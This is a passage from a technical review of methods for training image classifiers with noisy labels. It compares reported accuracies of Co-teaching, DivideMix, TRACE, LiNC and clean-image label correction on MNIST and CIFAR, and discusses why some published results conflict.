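| Reweighting (uses clean images) | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Joint optimisation | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Co-Correcting | 99.5% | 99.4% |

Co-Correcting has the highest accuracy, but at 45% noise it beats joint optimisation by only two test images in 10,000. Joint optimisation uses only one network, so a second network can't be essential on MNIST. We would expect PENCIL's drop from 99.5% to 68.4% if α was too large for the narrow gap at 45%, but differences in tuning could also explain it. Co-Correcting uses the noise rate to set both its drop rate and its λ, which was 3,000 at 20% noise and 4,000 at 45%.

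### The conflict over Co-teaching

Liu and colleagues report that Co-teaching failed at 45% noise, scoring 56.7%. Han and colleagues had reported 87.6% on the same dataset at the same noise rate. Ordinary training scored almost the same in both papers (56.7% and 56.5%), so the noise was probably similar.

Han and colleagues used nine convolutional layers and the Adam optimiser, while Liu and colleagues used six layers, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and randomly distorted images. Any of these differences could change how soon a network memorises wrong labels, and so how well Co-teaching works.

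The drop rate is a more likely cause. In Han and colleagues' own tests, halving it lowered Co-teaching's score by 21 points. Liu and colleagues' result with clean labels also suggests a problem with the settings. The correct drop rate for clean labels is zero, which makes Co-teaching the same as ordinary training, yet Co-teaching scored 94.5% and ordinary training scored 99.4%. A drop rate fixed at one value for every test could cause both failures, because it would be too high for clean labels and too low when 45% of labels are wrong.

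A copying error is also possible, because the published scores for Co-teaching and ordinary training at 45% noise are both 56.71%. Other baselines in the paper also look doubtful. For example, joint optimisation scored 36.2% on the lymph-node images with clean labels, which is worse than guessing between two classes.

Independent results support the 2018 paper. When Shi and colleagues reran Co-teaching on CIFAR-10 with 45% full-cycle noise, it beat ordinary training by 28 to 30 points. The failure on MNIST is therefore more likely due to Co-teaching's sensitivity to its settings than to a limit at 45% noise.

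### Label correction without clean images

*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (August 2026) addresses a weakness in the mixing rule of DivideMix and its successors. The rule gives the label a weight w and the prediction the remaining 1−w, so lowering the label's weight always raises the prediction's, even if the prediction is unreliable. The paper's add-on, TRACE, scores the two separately. If a label has a score of 0.2 and the network's top probability is 0.55, the label gets a weight of 0.2 and the prediction gets 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. The weights add up to 0.64 instead of 1, so the image counts for less in training.

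The label's score combines its loss, the agreement between two networks, and how much the image's nearest neighbours change from the early layers to the late ones. The neighbour comparison relies on wrong labels affecting the early layers less. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, 29% of mislabelled images lay closer to the average of their wrong class than to that of their true class in the first block of a ResNet-18, compared with 99.7% in the last block.

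The table gives test accuracy for methods that use neither clean images nor pretrained networks. In CIFAR-10, labels are flipped to similar classes at a nominal rate of 40%, which changes 20% of all labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, similar-class flip | CIFAR-100, 40% pair flip | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DivideMix (2020) | 92.1% | 52.3% | 74.2% |
| DivideMix with TRACE | 92.6% | 53.8% | 75.1% |
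| RoLR (2023) | 92.8% | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| RoLR with TRACE | 93.9% | 78.1% | 76.2% |
| ANNE (2025) | 95.7% | 66.4% | 78.1% |
| ANNE with TRACE | 96.4% | 67.2% | 78.8% |
| NegScale (2026) | 96.3% | 77.8% | 78.7% |

DivideMix scores 22 points lower on CIFAR-100 with 40% pair-flip noise than with 50% symmetric noise, even though fewer labels are wrong. TRACE recovers only 1.5 of those points. The best methods have nearly closed that gap and score far above the roughly 40% that ordinary training reaches at this noise rate. Many of the figures come from the methods' original papers, so the exact label flips on CIFAR-100 may differ between rows. None of the tests uses a noise rate as high as 45%.

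*CARE* (2026) tested pair flip on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, in which some classes have far more images than others. With 40% of labels flipped, its method raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.7%. Scores that high on unbalanced, noisy data suggest that the network was pretrained. Long-tailed data make relabelling harder because mislabelled images from a large class can outnumber the correctly labelled images in a small partner class, even when the flip rate is well below 50%.

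*LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026) returns to bootstrapping but learns a separate weight for each image. The weight falls when the loss on the given label is larger than the expected loss under the network's own predicted probabilities. After five epochs, the method sorts the weights into three groups and relabels only the images in the lowest group. With a pretrained network on ten medical datasets, this raised average last-epoch accuracy from 58.8% to 80.2% at 50% symmetric noise.

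Moturu and colleagues did not test pair flip, where their rule would have a much smaller gap in loss to detect. At 45% full-cycle noise, the loss on a wrong label exceeds the expected loss by 0.11, compared with 1.10 at 50% symmetric noise over ten classes (calculated here). They acknowledge that a network can confidently predict a wrong label when the same error recurs throughout the dataset, and pair flip is that kind of error.

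### Label correction with clean images

A small set of images with checked labels provides evidence that is independent of the network's predictions. Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, set aside 5,000 correctly labeled images from each CIFAR dataset. Their network has two outputs, one that predicts the true class and one that imitates the noisy labels. They run the second output on the correctly labeled images to simulate the wrong labels those images might have received. A small correction network then learns to recover the true class from the simulated label and the main network's internal features for the image.

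Every five epochs, a new correction network predicts labels for the noisy images. The training target is a weighted average of the original label and all the predictions so far, with weights chosen using clean images that the correction network hasn't trained on. A bad round of predictions can therefore get a weight near zero.

The table compares last-epoch accuracy with that of ordinary training. The network is a ResNet-34 that starts from random weights. The flips on CIFAR-10 affect only classes with a similar partner, and those on CIFAR-100 stay within each superclass.

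| Dataset and flip rate | Ordinary training | Closed-loop correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 88.5% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 79.9% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 70.2% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 62.8% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 46.6% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 30.8% | 63.2% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changes between 20% and 60% noise. The higher rate is beyond the 50% limit for the affected classes, but that limit no longer applies when clean images show which class is which. The 60% result on CIFAR-100 is less remarkable than it looks, because ordinary training reached 56.0% there at its best epoch. That would be very unlikely if wrong labels from a single partner class outnumbered the correct ones, so the wrong labels were probably spread over several classes in each superclass.

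With 1,000 clean images (ten per class) instead of 5,000, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 60.5% at a 40% flip rate and 53.6% at 60%. Accuracy fell even more when Lin and colleagues gave the correction network the classifier's final probabilities instead of its internal features. At the 60% flip rate, it dropped from 63.2% to 32.5%, barely above the accuracy of ordinary training.

*Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also relies on clean images but does not change the labels. A second network takes each image's features and label and produces multipliers for the classifier's class scores. The multipliers change the loss on a doubtful label, so training on it can still improve the classifier without a replacement label.
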